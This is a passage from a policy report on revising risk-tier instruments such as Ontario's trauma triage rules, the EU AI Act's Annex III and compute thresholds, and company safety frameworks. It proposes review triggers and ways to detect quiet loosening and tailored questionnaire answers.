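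Ontario revised its rules for deciding which injured people should go straight to a trauma centre, and Tillmann and colleagues measured the results for nearly five years. They found that undertriage fell by 15.2% when the new rules took full effect in June 2015, after adjustment for changes in the patients. It then rose by 2.4% a year, and at that rate the improvement would be gone in about seven years.

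The rules stayed the same during those years, so they probably did not cause the rise. Tillmann and colleagues suspect that the training that came with the new rules produced much of the improvement, and that paramedics gradually went back to relying on their own impressions. They could not confirm this because they had no access to the paramedics' notes.

Only regular measurement could show both the improvement under the new rules and its later decline. A test in the summer of 2015 alone would have made the rules look successful, while a comparison of only 2009 and 2019 would have shown severely injured people slightly less likely to reach a trauma centre directly. The measurements also suggested that the remedy is to keep giving paramedics feedback instead of rewriting the rules again.

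### Who can revise the AI instruments

The AI Act lets the European Commission amend parts of it without new legislation, although Parliament or the Council can object. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it is at least as risky as those already listed and falls within the eight existing areas. A companion chatbot that harmed lonely teenagers would not obviously fit any of these areas, so listing it might take a new law. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Article 112 requires the Commission to review every year whether the list needs changing.

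| Instrument | Who can change it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk uses | European Commission | Only within the eight areas |
| EU exemption conditions, Article 6(3) | European Commission | Needs concrete and reliable evidence |
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Has to reflect the state of the art |
| California's compute threshold | State legislature | Needs a new law; a state department recommends updates |
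| Canada's questions and points | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Few formal limits |
| Company capability thresholds | The company | Its own policy, plus publication rules in some states |

Someone has to decide what a tier is for before anyone can tell whether a change to its threshold is a correction. The Commission can amend the compute threshold to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but these can justify opposite changes. If the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If the aim is to catch only the few most advanced models, it should rise as computing gets cheaper and more companies pass it.

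Companies can revise their thresholds fastest. This is useful in a field that changes every few months, but they also bear the cost of their own safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that the security measures for one of its tiers had to withstand, excluding some insiders. About a week later it released its first model in that tier. Anthropic recorded the change in its published policy and may have had good technical reasons for it, but it loosened the tier's requirements without renaming the tier.

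California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see what changed, but only afterward.

### When to review an instrument

Waiting for a scandal is a poor way to schedule a review. An authority could commit in advance to reviewing its instrument if any of these things happened:

- A random audit of the low tier found more high-risk systems than an agreed number.
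- The share of systems in the high tier changed by more than a quarter in a year.
- Raters who redid a sample of classifications agreed clearly less often than in the original study.
- A system in the low tier caused serious harm.
- Raters could not classify a new type of system.
- Two years had passed since the last review.

These numbers are only suggestions, but an authority can calculate how often a given trigger would lead to a review. Suppose it accepts a low tier in which 1% of systems are high-risk, and it audits 74 systems from that tier each year. If three high-risk finds trigger a review, a tier that meets the 1% standard would be reviewed by chance only about 4% of the time. If the true share had risen to 5%, the audit would trigger a review 72% of the time. A trigger of two finds would catch that rise about 89% of the time, but it would also cause a needless review of a sound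 tier about one year in six.

A trigger should start an investigation rather than change the tiers automatically. A single serious incident might reveal a badly worded question, or it might be one of the misses expected from any instrument with a sensitivity below 100%. The two-year limit covers slow changes like the one in Ontario, where no single year would have looked alarming.

### Telling a correction from a quiet loosening

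Almost any change that puts fewer systems in the high tier can look like a correction of false alarms. The best check is to classify the same systems with the old and new versions and have a blinded panel examine those whose tier changes.

Suppose an authority does this with 500 systems, and 30 move down a tier and four move up. The panel finds that six of the 30 and three of the four are truly high-risk.

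| | Moved down | Moved up | Net effect of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high-risk | 6 | 3 | 3 more misses |
| Not high-risk | 24 | 1 | 23 fewer false alarms |

The new version avoids about eight false alarms for each extra miss. If the authority has said that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the change is an improvement. If it has said 20 times, the change makes the instrument too lenient by the authority's own standard, even if the new wording sounds sensible. The authority could still decide that its old ratio was wrong, but it should say so openly.

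The circumstances of a change can also suggest whether it is a genuine correction. A correction usually starts with evidence of a particular error, as version 4 of the ESI did, and often moves some cases up and others down. A change deserves more suspicion if every affected system moves to a lower tier, if the organisation that proposed it has a product just above the old threshold, or if it takes effect shortly before that product's release. None of this proves bad faith, because a company may only discover that a threshold is badly worded when a model gets close to it.

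A few rules would make it harder to loosen the instrument unnoticed. The authority could publish each proposed change, with a comparison of the old and new versions, before the change takes effect, and classify any system already under review with the old version. It could also number the versions and print the number beside every tier, so that nobody compares Level II ratings from different versions.

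### Answers tailored to the form

Once people know what lowers a score, some will write their answers to fit. The Emergency Nurses Association describes similar pressure in emergency departments, where colleagues push triage nurses to downgrade patients because of crowding. It also warns hospitals not to use ESI levels to manipulate statistics such as the time from arrival to a heart tracing. To prevent this, it says an assigned level should change only if the patient's condition does, and the nurse must record what changed and why.

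An online questionnaire could enforce a similar rule by saving every draft. If a provider first answers that its tool ranks applicants, sees that this leads to the high tier, and then answers that it only "organises" them, the reviewer should see both answers. The provider would have to explain each such change to the reviewer, though many will be honest corrections.

Respondents also have less room to tailor their answers when the questions are about checkable facts. They can interpret "Does the tool substantially influence decisions?" in whatever way suits them, but an auditor can look up the answer to "What share of the applicants in the bottom half of the ranking got an interview last year?" The reviewer can also compare the form with documents written for other readers, since a company may tell the regulator that its tool plays a minor role while telling customers that it cuts hiring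 time in half.

For instruments with scores, the authority can look for clustering just below a cut-off. Suppose 40 systems score from 48% to 50% on Canada's scale and ten score from 51% to 53%. If systems were equally likely to fall on either side, a split that uneven would occur far less than once in 10,000 times. Fewer systems may naturally have higher scores, so the authority should compare this drop with drops elsewhere on the scale.

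A cluster of scores just below a tier line doesn't show whether any providers slanted their answers, or which ones did. The Canadian assessment rewards agencies that reach 80% of the mitigation points, and an agency that adds a real safeguard to get there is doing what the rule intends. The authority should audit more of the systems just below the line and check that their safeguards exist, while continuing its random audits of the rest of the tier.

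Keeping the points secret would make tailoring answers harder, but outsiders could not check how an agency reached a system's risk level, and large companies that file many forms would probably work out the points anyway. A better compromise is to publish the questions and points but have a trained reviewer, rather than the provider, fill in the form. The provider would supply the documents and a working copy of the system. This costs more per system, so an authority with little money could start with the systems that score just below a cut-off.
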